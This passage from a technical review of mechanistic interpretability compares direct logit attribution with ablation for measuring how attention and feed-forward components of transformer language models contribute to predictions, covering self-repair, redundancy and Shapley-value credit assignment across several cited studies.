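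In the normalized version of the earlier toy model, the frozen scale is 3. The embedding therefore contributes 1/3, attention 0 and the feed-forward layer 2/3, which add up to the actual logit of 1. But these terms don't predict the result of deleting a layer. Subtracting the feed-forward layer's term leaves 0.33, whereas deleting the layer and recomputing the logit gave 0.45.

### Feed-forward units as lists of promoted tokens

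The dot product of a unit's write vector with each token's readout direction gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, not just the predicted one. The unit's activation multiplies all these scores by the same number. Geva and colleagues (2021) described feed-forward layers as key-value memories, with the read vectors as keys and the write vectors as values. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) then interpreted the values as promoting concepts in the vocabulary. On this view, a feed-forward layer adds together many lists of promoted tokens, each weighted by its unit's activation.

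In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) describes a 12-block model that continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with *worst*. One feed-forward unit near the end of the model promotes *best*, *worst* and *first*, with *worst* ranked second. A unit in the next block promotes *hell*, *dead* and *crime*. The first unit's preference for superlatives and the second's for negative words together favour *worst*, though neither list alone explains the choice. The attention heads' outputs give incoherent lists, with *worst* below rank 44,000.

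Oskin's later paper gives a reason not to conclude from such examples that only feed-forward layers choose words. It names a component by collecting the predictions to which the component contributes most, instead of decoding its write vector. With this method, attention channels and feed-forward units produce coherent sets of tokens at similar rates. The sets for channels include numbers, sentence openings and the punctuation that closes a clause. Channels become nameable about two blocks later in the model than units.

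The token-list picture also needs two refinements. First, an activation can be negative, which reverses the unit's effect on the tokens in its list. If *cat* is at the top of the list, a negative activation lowers the logit of *cat*. This hardly matters in GPT-2, where none of the components carrying a prediction fire negatively, but it matters much more in the gated feed-forward layers of modern models. Oskin found that 48 percent of the components carrying a prediction in Llama-3.2 1B, and 47 percent in Qwen2.5 1.5B, fire negatively.

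Oskin tested the names by amplifying single components and checking whether the logits of the tokens on their lists moved as expected. When the lists left out the sign, only 4 to 11 percent of edits to negatively firing components in these two models worked as expected. When the lists included the sign, 96 to 97 percent of all edits worked as expected.

Second, a component's list of tokens is usually broad. In Oskin's main model, only 0.1% of components write towards a single token. A typical contributor's output has a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction that the readout needs. Adding the contributors together, strongest first, raises the cosine to 0.45. Their outputs share a small push towards the predicted token but differ in their other effects, so they are nearly at right angles to one another. The write vector also doesn't determine which of its tokens the component will help to predict.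 About half of the variance in a component's contribution comes from how strongly it fires, which depends on the context.

### A forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used direct logit attribution to study why models output words that the user has forbidden. Rana had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-block model, complete 2,500 prompts with a single word, such as *Paris* for the capital of France, then repeated the prompts with an instruction not to use that word.

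Rana measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word without the instruction to avoid it. With the instruction, the model used the word in 5 percent of sampled answers when this probability was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was at least 0.8. For the analysis of layers, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer contained the forbidden word when it chose the most likely token at each step.

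The table compares failures and successes among the prompts with a probability of at least 0.8. It shows the last block's direct effects, in logits, on the forbidden word's first token. The final column gives that token's probability.

| Outcome with the instruction | Feed-forward layer | Attention layer | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (465 prompts) | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 | 0.22 |
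| Failure (438 prompts) | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 | 0.86 |

In the last block, the feed-forward layer pushes towards the forbidden word even when the model avoids it, while attention pushes slightly against it in both failures and successes. The two layers' combined contribution differs by 3.17 logits between failures and successes, and the feed-forward layer accounts for 2.77 of those (87 percent). Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly identical in the two groups, and the model gives the word's first token almost the same probability (0.94 and 0.93), so a stronger initial pull towards the word doesn't by itself explain the failures. The instruction changes the last block's output more in some prompts than in others, and most of that difference appears in the feed-forward layer.

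This locates the difference but doesn't explain where it comes from. The last position holds the same piece of chat formatting in every prompt, so any information there about France, Paris or the instruction must have arrived through attention. The 2.77-logit difference therefore reflects how the feed-forward layer responds to what attention layers delivered, in this block or earlier ones, but direct logit attribution credits all of it to the feed-forward layer.

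The amount of attention on the instruction doesn't explain the difference either. At the last position, Rana found almost the same attention weights on the forbidden word in failures and successes (0.011 and 0.012), and the same weight on "Do not" (0.006). The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. The heads could still have moved different information with similar weights.

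The table has other limitations. A failure is defined by the word appearing, which requires its logit to be high relative to its competitors', so some of the gap between the groups follows from the definition. The table also gives only the raw logit of one token. If competing words gained 3 logits as well, the larger push would not change the answer. Finally, the table covers only one block, although the feed-forward layers of the preceding blocks also push towards the word.

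Rana checked the location by activation patching, copying the model's internal state at the last position from the run without the instruction into the run with it. In successes, patching after one of the first 18 blocks changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, while patching after the second-to-last block raised it by 0.24. In failures, patching after the later blocks lowered the probability by up to 0.15. The patching sample drew equally from all levels of initial probability, so it contained many failures in which the word was initially unlikely and the instruction had made it more likely.

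The test supports the view that the instruction's effect is present at the last position by the late blocks. It doesn't show how much of that effect comes from attention layers and how much from feed-forward layers. Rana also patched single attention outputs, which changed the probability by at most 0.10, but didn't patch feed-forward outputs for comparison.

### How many components carry a prediction

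A whole layer's direct effect is a sum, so large pushes in opposite directions can cancel out within it. Oskin split the layers into single feed-forward units and single attention channels and asked how many are needed to account for 90 percent of a prediction. The number depends on which total the 90 percent is measured against.

If $\kappa_u$ is the direct effect of component $u$, there are three possible denominators:

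$$N = \sum_u \kappa_u, \qquad P = \sum_u \max(\kappa_u, 0), \qquad A = \sum_u |\kappa_u|$$

$N$ is the net push, after opposing contributions cancel. $P$ counts only pushes towards the token, and $A$ counts pushes in both directions as positive amounts. All three exclude the embedding, which also reaches the readout but is not a layer's output.

The number of components needed to account for 90 percent of a prediction depends on which total is used. Suppose one component contributes 8 logits and another 2, while 200 small components contribute +0.5 each and 200 more contribute −0.5 each. The small ones cancel, so the net is 10, and the two large components are enough to reach 90 percent of it. It takes 180 components to reach 90 percent of the positive contributions, which sum to 110, and 360 to reach 90 percent of the absolute values, which sum to 210.

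Trained models have much more cancellation than this example. Oskin analysed 115 confident predictions from the 12-block model, which was trained on web text and has 46,080 components. The median counts were:

| Denominator | Components needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute contributions | 23,971 |

The absolute count includes half of the model and is 452 times the net count. The pushes away from the predicted token add up to about 20 times the net push, so the pushes towards it add up to about 21 times the net push. The 53 components supply nine tenths of the net push but only about 4 percent of the total push towards the token. Saying that they "carry" the prediction assumes that the remaining pushes in both directions can be ignored because they cancel.

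Oskin defends this assumption by testing whether the negative pushes target particular tokens. If they were part of the decision, a token that nearly won should receive more of them than an unrelated token. The test used pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led the model to different predictions. For the token that lost, the negative pushes added up to 0.96 times the positive ones. The ratio was 0.97 for another plausible candidate and 1.02 for a random token. Losing tokens also had a positive net push in at least 95 percent of pairs. They lost because the winner got a larger push, typically by 3 to 5 logits. Oskin found no components that mainly suppressed a particular token.

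That makes it reasonable to treat most of the opposing pushes as background activity, at least for ordinary text. The model may still suppress a word when instructed to. In the forbidden-word study, attention in the last blocks pushed against the word more strongly with the instruction than without it.

Oskin found that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for 74 percent of what a typical block adds. Replacing a single block's output with the map's output at the last position left the predicted token unchanged in a median of 92 percent of cases. Oskin interprets this background as carrying information between blocks and keeping the stream organized. The measurement combines attention and feed-forward outputs, so it doesn't show which contributes more.

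Dividing by the net also causes practical problems, because the net can be close to zero or negative. In another copy of the same model trained from a different starting point, four attention channels wrote almost the same large vectors at every position. The net count fell to one or two components, although the model's predictions were as confident as those of the other copies. Subtracting each component's average output brought the count back up to 94.

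### What attention's 27 percent is a share of

In Oskin's main model, the 90 percent set has 53 components, made up of about 14 attention channels (27 percent) and 39 feed-forward units. The 27 percent is attention's share of the components, not of the logit, because each component counts once whether it supplies a tenth of the net push or a hundredth.

Attention channels make up 20 percent of the model's components and a somewhat larger share of the set. Most studies treat the head, which has 64 channels in this model, as the smallest part of attention. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of single channels, attention's share of the set rose to 45 percent and the size of the set fell from 53 to 24.

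These medians imply about 11 heads and 13 feed-forward units. Grouping the channels therefore removed about two thirds of the feed-forward units from the set, though the units themselves had not changed. This is probably because many channels contribute too little to be included individually but add up to a large amount within a head. When the heads supply more of the 90 percent, fewer feed-forward units are needed to reach it.

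Some shares depend on how the contributions are grouped. For example, suppose an attention head has two channels that contribute +4 and −3, and two feed-forward units contribute +2 and +1. The four contributions sum to 4.

| How to calculate attention's share | Channels separate | Channels grouped into a head |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the net | 25% | 25% |
| Share of positive contributions | 57% | 25% |
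| Share of absolute contributions | 70% | 25% |
| Share of members in the 90 percent set | 100% | 33% |

Grouping channels into heads leaves only the share of the net unchanged, because a head's contribution is the sum of its channels' contributions. The other rows change because grouping lets the two channels cancel before they are counted. Grouping happens to lower attention's share in this example, but in Oskin's model it raised the share of members.

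A layer's share of the net push can fall below 0 or exceed 100 percent. In the successful prompts of the forbidden-word study, the feed-forward layer supplies 114 percent of the last block's net push towards the word and attention supplies −14 percent. Such percentages are harder to interpret than the original logits.

Oskin also applied the method to twelve models trained by other groups and reports attention's share for eleven of them. The table counts attention by channel, and its last column gives the share of the set's members in the last quarter of the blocks.

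| Model | Components in the 90 percent set | Attention's share of them | In the last quarter of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 77 | 22% | 67% |
| OPT 125M | 30 | 33% | 76% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 59 | 26% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75 | 24% | 87% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 193 | 40% | 55% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 64 | 38% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 95 | 34% | 85% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 126 | 37% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 130 | 34% | 87% |
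| Llama-3.2 3B | 153 | 37% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 327 | 30% | 81% |

Feed-forward units make up most of the set in every model, and attention channels make up 22 to 40 percent. Attention's share doesn't clearly follow model size, family or activation function. The models also differ in how many attention channels they have. In GPT-2, attention channels are 20 percent of all components and 22 percent of the set, so they are barely overrepresented. In Gemma-3 1B, they are 13 percent of all components and 40 percent of the set, about three times their share of all components.

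Training details can change attention's share as much as switching to a different model. Oskin trained two versions of a model with sigmoid activations, identical except that one had a small penalty that encouraged activations to be close to 0 or 1. Attention's share was 25 percent with the penalty and 46 percent without it. In one copy of the main model that had trained badly, a single attention channel reached the 90 percent on its own, so attention's share was 100 percent.

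### Comparing the credit with what deletion does

Direct effects are an imperfect measure of importance, because deleting a component can lower the predicted token's score by less than the component's direct effect. In Oskin's main model, deleting the leading components lowered the score by only 42 to 50 percent of their direct effects. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but normalization may also contribute. In the toy model, deleting the feed-forward layer lowers the score by only 83 percent of its direct effect, even though no later layer can compensate.

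Direct effects are still a fair guide to which components matter. Removing the top 128 components changed nearly every prediction, while removing randomly chosen components changed at most 5 percent over the range tested. When components were removed one at a time, the correlation between a component's share of the direct push and the loss from removing it was 0.60. The loss was about a third of a logit for components credited with less than 5 percent of the push, and over two logits for those credited with more than 15 percent. However, direct effects overstate the loss from removing the leading group by roughly a factor of two.

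The choice of denominator also affects this test, because each denominator has its own way of ranking components. Oskin removed the top components under each ranking and measured the ratio of the drop in the target's logit to the average change in other logits. For the top 64, the ratio was 5.5 when ranking by signed effect and 3.2 when ranking by absolute effect. An absolute ranking includes large negative contributors, and removing those can raise the target's logit.

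Direct effects also favour late layers. In Oskin's main model, the second half of the blocks gets about twice as much credit as the first half. But deleting the top 16 components from either half changed almost the same share of predictions (32 percent for the second half and 29 percent for the first).

One reason is that late layers write mostly in directions the readout uses, whereas early layers often write information for other layers to process. What an early layer writes may also be lost before the readout. Oskin inserted vectors at different depths and found that those added before the second block kept only about a tenth of their direction at the readout, while those added in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

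Direct logit attribution is misleading when one layer erases what an earlier layer wrote. It gives the earlier layer full credit for what it wrote and the later layer an equal and opposite amount. The total is right, but both layers appear to influence the output when neither does. Oskin cites work by Janiak and colleagues on a four-layer transformer in which later components removed about 90 percent of one head's output. They recommend using direct attribution together with activation patching.

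This bias affects the comparison between attention and feed-forward layers if the two contribute at different depths. Oskin found some evidence that they do by searching for small sets of components that can produce a prediction alone. The search keeps one set at the last position, zeroes every other component there, and lets the kept ones recompute. In the main model, a median of 8 components was enough to reproduce the token, whereas 8 random ones never were. In the twelve outside models, the median ranged from 2 to 16.

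In most of the models examined, attention made up a larger share of these sets in the middle third of the network than in the last third. The shares were 22 to 54 percent in the middle third and 19 to 35 percent in the last. A measure that gives more weight to late layers would therefore tend to understate attention's role.

However, the small sets don't establish how much each kind of layer contributes. Starting the search from different components often led to a different set, and a fifth of the pairs of sets shared no components. A prediction can have several sufficient sets with different proportions of attention. The test also leaves all other positions intact, so an attention channel in the set can still use everything the model has computed there.

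### Attention that supplies a later feed-forward layer

The main limit of direct logit attribution is that it omits a layer's effect through later layers, such as the information attention supplied to the feed-forward layer in the toy model. Attention often contributes this way in trained models too, so the method tends to undercount it.

One of Oskin's examples shows such a chain. The model reads a passage about football that ends "then you just" and predicts *have*. An attention channel in the second block feeds a feed-forward unit in the second-to-last block, which feeds another in the last block. This last unit promotes *have* above every other token. The attention channel promotes *have* only weakly, and the word is below rank 999 in its list. Yet the channel is the only component in the sufficient set whose deletion from the intact model changes the prediction. Its direct effect includes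 only its own small push toward *have*, not what passes through the two feed-forward units.

Direct effects answer a narrower question than deletion does, but they answer it very well. They are exact for the run being measured, since the terms add up to the logit without any fitted model or approximation. They also take little computation, because one run gives the direct effects of every component, while deletion needs a new run for each component or group. This let Oskin collect the leading contributors to 1.5 million predictions in minutes. And because direct effects are additive, unlike deletion losses, one can combine units into layers, or channels into heads, without counting anything twice.

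The same arithmetic can also credit some of the components that contribute indirectly. A feed-forward unit's input, like a logit, comes from a sum of earlier outputs, so one can split it among the components that supplied it. Oskin did this for every feed-forward unit in the 90 percent set, then for the units that supplied those, and so on until no new components appeared. In the main model, the set grew from 53 components to 736, or 1.6 percent of the total.

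Units do depend on the earlier components linked to them. Deleting the eight components that contributed most to a unit's activation reduced that activation to 34 percent of its original value, while deleting eight random earlier components left it essentially unchanged.

Across the models, attention makes up between a third and three fifths of these larger sets, compared with 22 to 46 percent of the direct sets in the models that trained normally. Including the suppliers therefore seems to give attention a larger role, as one would expect if much of what attention does is bring in information for feed-forward layers. But the procedure traces only the suppliers of feed-forward units. It stops at attention channels because their input comes partly from other positions, so the count leaves out any feed-forward units that helped compute that input at those positions.

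## Measuring what a prediction loses when a component is deleted

Ablation captures the indirect contributions that direct logit attribution leaves out, but the result also depends on how researchers delete the component and how the rest of the model responds.

### The choices in an ablation

To run an ablation, a researcher must choose a component, the positions at which to replace its output, what to replace it with, and which outcome to measure, and each choice can change the result.

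The simplest replacement for a deleted component's output is zero. But later layers were trained with the component's usual output, so zero can disrupt them even when the component adds no information about the prompt. Mean ablation instead inserts the component's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation inserts its output on a different prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes building small submodels by ablating everything a task doesn't need. With zero ablation, the submodel needed more components to perform well.

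Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss when the component always outputs } a\big]$$

No replacement that ignores the current prompt can give a lower average loss than $a^*$, the best constant vector. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling averages the loss over many constants, so its result can't be lower than the loss from the best one. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is found by gradient descent. The increase in loss that remains with $a^*$ is a closer measure of how much the component's information about the prompt helps the prediction, because it leaves out the extra damage from a badly chosen vector.

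Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacements on one scale. They take two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a unit's activations on the two, and $\Delta$ its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. Replacing the activation with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

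A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the unit its activation on the other prompt. Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing it with the mean, 3, is a dose of 0 on both prompts. Replacing it with zero doesn't remove the signal on either prompt. The dose is −3 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and triples it, and +3 on the false statement, which only triples it. Resampling from the same pair leaves the activation unchanged half the time and swaps it the other half.

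Replacing a component's output also changes the length of the residual stream vector, and so the final normalization. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda deleted one head of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head shortened the final vector on all of these tokens, mean ablation did so on 98.75 percent, and resampling on 90.66 percent. For another head, followed only by the final normalization, zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect had favored that token.

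Restricting which tokens an attention layer can attend to is a milder intervention than deleting it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, let heads attend only to the first token and the current one, which already receive 64 to 80 percent of the attention from the last position in the six models tested. The heads keep working but can't bring in anything from the rest of the prompt. On prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the intact models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in 45 to 58 percent of cases. Restricting every attention layer from some depth onwards raised this to 64 to 69 percent. These figures use the best starting depth for each model, so they somewhat overstate the improvement, but they show that late attention can make a prediction worse. Reading the answer from an intermediate layer, which skips the late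 feed-forward layers too, reached only 54 to 62 percent, so those feed-forward layers were probably helping.

The choice of positions determines which computations the test can detect. Replacing a feed-forward layer's output only at the last position leaves intact what the layer computed about earlier words, which attention can still copy to the last position. Replacing the output at every position removes that information too.

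The choice of outcome measure matters because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If a token has one serious competitor and the two start level, a drop of 2 logits relative to that competitor takes the token's probability from 0.50 to 0.12. If the token starts 9.2 logits ahead, the same drop takes it from 0.9999 to 0.9993. Loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, also changes little for confident correct predictions, but it does rise noticeably when a token that was already unlikely loses logits.

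### A 65 to 35 split

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, attribute 65 percent of the total effect to feed-forward layers and 35 percent to attention. The task is to transform a sentence grammatically, such as turning "It seems that John is honest" into "John seems to be honest". The dataset has ten such transformations, including passives and questions. The model has 8 billion parameters and 32 blocks, and is apparently the Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on the same task.

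They zeroed every attention head and every feed-forward layer, one at a time. For component $c$, sentence $s$ and a target token $t^*$ that marks the correct transformation, the effect is the drop in probability:

$$\Delta p^{(c)} = p_{\text{clean}}(t^* \mid s) - p^{(c)}_{\text{ablated}}(t^* \mid s)$$

They then summed the effects over layers. If the heads' effects are simply added, the feed-forward share is

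$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta p^{(\mathrm{FF}_l)}}{\sum_l \Delta p^{(\mathrm{FF}_l)} + \sum_l \sum_h \Delta p^{(l,h)}}$$

The method section doesn't specify how a layer's heads are combined, or whether a head whose removal helps the prediction counts as negative. No single head was a bottleneck. The last nine or so blocks accounted for 38 percent of the total effect, somewhat more than their share of the model's depth.

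A sum of single-head effects isn't comparable with a sum of whole-layer effects, even in a model with no interactions. Suppose 32 heads each add 0.1 logits to the target's lead over its only competitor and the feed-forward layer adds 3.2, so the two layers contribute equally. The table shows the effect of deleting the heads one at a time and the feed-forward layer whole, when the target starts 4 logits ahead or 4 behind.

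| Starting probability | Sum of 32 single-head drops | Drop without the feed-forward layer | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 17% |
| 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 76% |

Deleting the whole attention layer would give 50 percent in both rows. The distortion arises because many small steps from a flat part of the curve that turns logits into probabilities don't add up to one large step. The fine-tuned Llama produced exactly the right sentence for 96 percent of single transformations, so its targets probably had high probabilities before any deletion, as in the first row. If so, 35 percent is an underestimate for attention.

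Two other problems could bias the comparison, though in less certain directions. Heads in the same layer can compensate for one another, in which case deleting any one of them harms the prediction little, although deleting all of them would harm it a lot. And zeroing a whole feed-forward layer takes the model further from its normal states than zeroing one head does, so part of that effect may be general disruption that has little to do with grammar. The 65 percent figure supports the claim that these predictions are more sensitive to losing a typical feed-forward layer than a typical head, but it doesn't establish how much each kind of layer contributes to the prediction. Chen and colleagues would have had to zero whole attention layers as well and report the change in logits to establish that.

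### Self-repair

Even well-matched deletions can understate a component's role if later layers compensate for what was removed. To measure this compensation in their 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. They did this for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts.

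In one example, deleting attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the same token's logit much more. Many late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer that promoted it was deleted. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The direct effect removed was the best predictor of the response at layer 23 of 32, where it predicted 92 percent of the variance. Feed-forward layers produced almost all of the response there, while attention layers produced most of it after deletions at earlier layers.

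Rushing and Nanda studied the deletion of single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and deleting it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average, and for the same head it could restore almost none of the lost logit on one token and more than all of it on another.

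Part of it comes from the final normalization. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the deletion, and no later layer responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the result is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, and they treat the number as a rough guide. Feed-forward units supply another part. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful unit in the last layer made up at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases studied. The units involved differ from prompt to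 prompt.

This history left open whether self-repair is similar in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models trained on the same data. The prompts are of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the outcome is the lead of *Mary* over *John*. Certain attention heads retrieve *Mary*. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. The researchers split the loss after deleting retrieval heads exactly:

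$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the lead lost at the output, and $D$ is the direct effect removed. $R$ is the gain from weaker suppression, $B$ is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the change due to normalization. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the top ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

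For the Pythia models, the researchers adjusted the deletions to remove roughly the same direct effect from each. They also repeated the test while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Lead lost | Lead lost with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
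| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the lead grew slightly after the deletion, so a researcher relying on ablation would have concluded that the retrieval heads were useless. In the three larger models, the lead fell by more than half of what the heads had supplied. One reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. Suppression reduced the lead by 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. Some heads in the larger models still responded in ways that protected the lead. When these were held fixed, the lead fell by more than the retrieval heads' direct effect, so the deletion must also have weakened other components.

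Model size can't be the only factor. The model McGrath and colleagues studied is about as large as Pythia-6.9B and recovered much more, although on a different task and after whole layers were deleted. Gupta and colleagues also tested only one kind of sentence. Still, their result rules out a fixed correction for self-repair, such as doubling every ablation effect. Oskin found that the loss from deleting leading components is about half of their summed direct effects, but that ratio can't serve as a general correction either.

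The word "repair" suggests that later layers detect a fault and step in. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are doing what they always do. Their task is to judge statements true or false, and in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two feed-forward units carry 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core units by steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A deletion gives only one point on this curve, which can't distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that responds in proportion. For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a sloping line:

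$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at other doses with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The slope was negative for 52 components, which therefore oppose the core signal even in the intact model. The researchers picked components that write words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may be different among other components.

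A component of this kind needn't have a negative contribution overall. With $\mathrm{own}_r = 3$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it adds 2 logits while the core signal is intact and 3 when the signal is gone. It would look like a backup, even though the component itself hasn't changed. The same law could cover both the suppression and the backup that Gupta and colleagues count separately. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, and seven of them followed the law.

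They attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to normalization, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The difference in interventions probably explains the gap. Swapping one unit's activation for its value on a matched prompt may not reduce the residual stream's norm much, whereas replacing the whole output of a strongly active head usually does.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compared direct effects with the effects of deletion for both kinds of layer. They collected solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and got the rest of the working right. The problems were determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals that require integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured how far the wrong sign's logit exceeded the opposite sign's.

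At that position they ablated late heads one at a time, replacing their outputs with zeros in Gemma, Mistral and Phi and with average outputs in Llama and Qwen. They removed only part of the feed-forward layers' output, the component along the direction that separates minus from plus in the readout. They did this first for single layers, then for a set of layers identified on separate data. The table gives the average change, in logits, in the wrong sign's lead over the correct sign on determinant errors.

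| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single feed-forward layer | Identified feed-forward layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 |

The Phi head's effect appeared in the first batch of cases but vanished when the researchers repeated the test. In Qwen, removing five layers together caused a loss of 2.52 logits, more than five times the loss from removing the strongest one alone. Those layers compensate for one another, so adding up their separate losses would understate their combined effect.

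Direct logit attribution can miss a head's indirect contribution, as it did in Gemma. On the integrals, the head with the largest direct effect contributed only −0.01 logits to the wrong sign, while the strongest feed-forward layer contributed 2.95. Yet zeroing one head in layer 60 lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.01 logits in the first batch and 0.45 in the held-out batch, and zeroing another raised it by 1.36 and 0.51. Zeroing control heads had no effect.

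These heads barely write towards either sign, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads act through the feed-forward layers that follow. This is the most likely route, but they infer it from the lack of a direct effect. Zeroing the heads while holding the later feed-forward outputs fixed would confirm it if the effect disappeared.

The paper still ranks feed-forward layers above attention here, but the held-out evidence for that ranking is weaker than it appears. Removing all the heads that favoured the wrong sign caused a loss of 0.80 logits, and removing the identified feed-forward layers caused a loss of 0.91. The paper instead compares the 0.80 with a feed-forward loss of 1.73, but the 1.73 covers only cases where the wrong sign led by at least 2 logits, while the 0.80 covers all cases. The gap was wider in the first batch, with a loss of 1.64 for the heads and 2.86 for the feed-forward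 layers.

Phi has the opposite mismatch. One of its heads had a direct effect of 2.89 logits on determinants and 3.99 on integrals, larger than that of any feed-forward layer, but deleting it had almost no effect. Removing the sign direction from the identified feed-forward layers did less damage than removing it from five layers chosen at random. A stronger intervention, which also zeroed some attention heads, reduced the wrong sign's lead by 6.70 logits. That lead had averaged 19.5 logits, so no predicted sign changed, and the reduction would not have been visible in the probabilities.

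Agarwal and colleagues say attention is not "the carrier" of the sign. Their test supports this only for the last step, in which late layers write the sign at one position, because it covers just 5 to 12 late heads per model and does not alter attention at any earlier position. Some attention layer must still have brought in the matrix entries and preceding terms that determine the correct sign.

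### Sharing credit between components that interact

In the simplest case of redundancy, either of two components can supply 2 logits by itself, and having both adds nothing more. The prediction loses those 2 logits only when both components are deleted. The table compares this backup pair with the pair in series from the toy example near the start, in which the feed-forward layer worked only if attention had written first.

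| | Backup pair | Pair in series |
|---|---|---|
| Logits from A alone | 2 | 0 |
| Logits from B alone | 2 | 0 |
| Logits from both | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from deleting A or B | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 4 |

Single deletions give the backup pair no credit at all and the pair in series twice the credit available.

Real models have large redundant groups. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search that found 54 sets of attention heads whose joint deletion leads a model to a chosen answer. In the 50 sets with more than one head, deleting any single head alone did not produce the change. With the whole set deleted, restoring just one head before the model read the prompt undid the change for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads. This high count is mostly a result of the search, which kept dropping heads from each set until the remaining deletions were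 barely enough to cause the change, so it doesn't show that the model normally depends on each head.

The Shapley value, which split the credit evenly in the toy example, works for any number of components. One adds the components to the model in some order, records how much each improves the result when it arrives, and averages over all orders. For $n$ components and a score $v$,

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[ v(\text{those before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{those before } i) \Big]$$

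The backup pair can be added in two orders. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 2 logits, and the other adds 0. Each component therefore averages 1 logit, and the shares sum to the 2 logits that the pair supplies. Single deletions can't replace this calculation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that leave-one-out values are not Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

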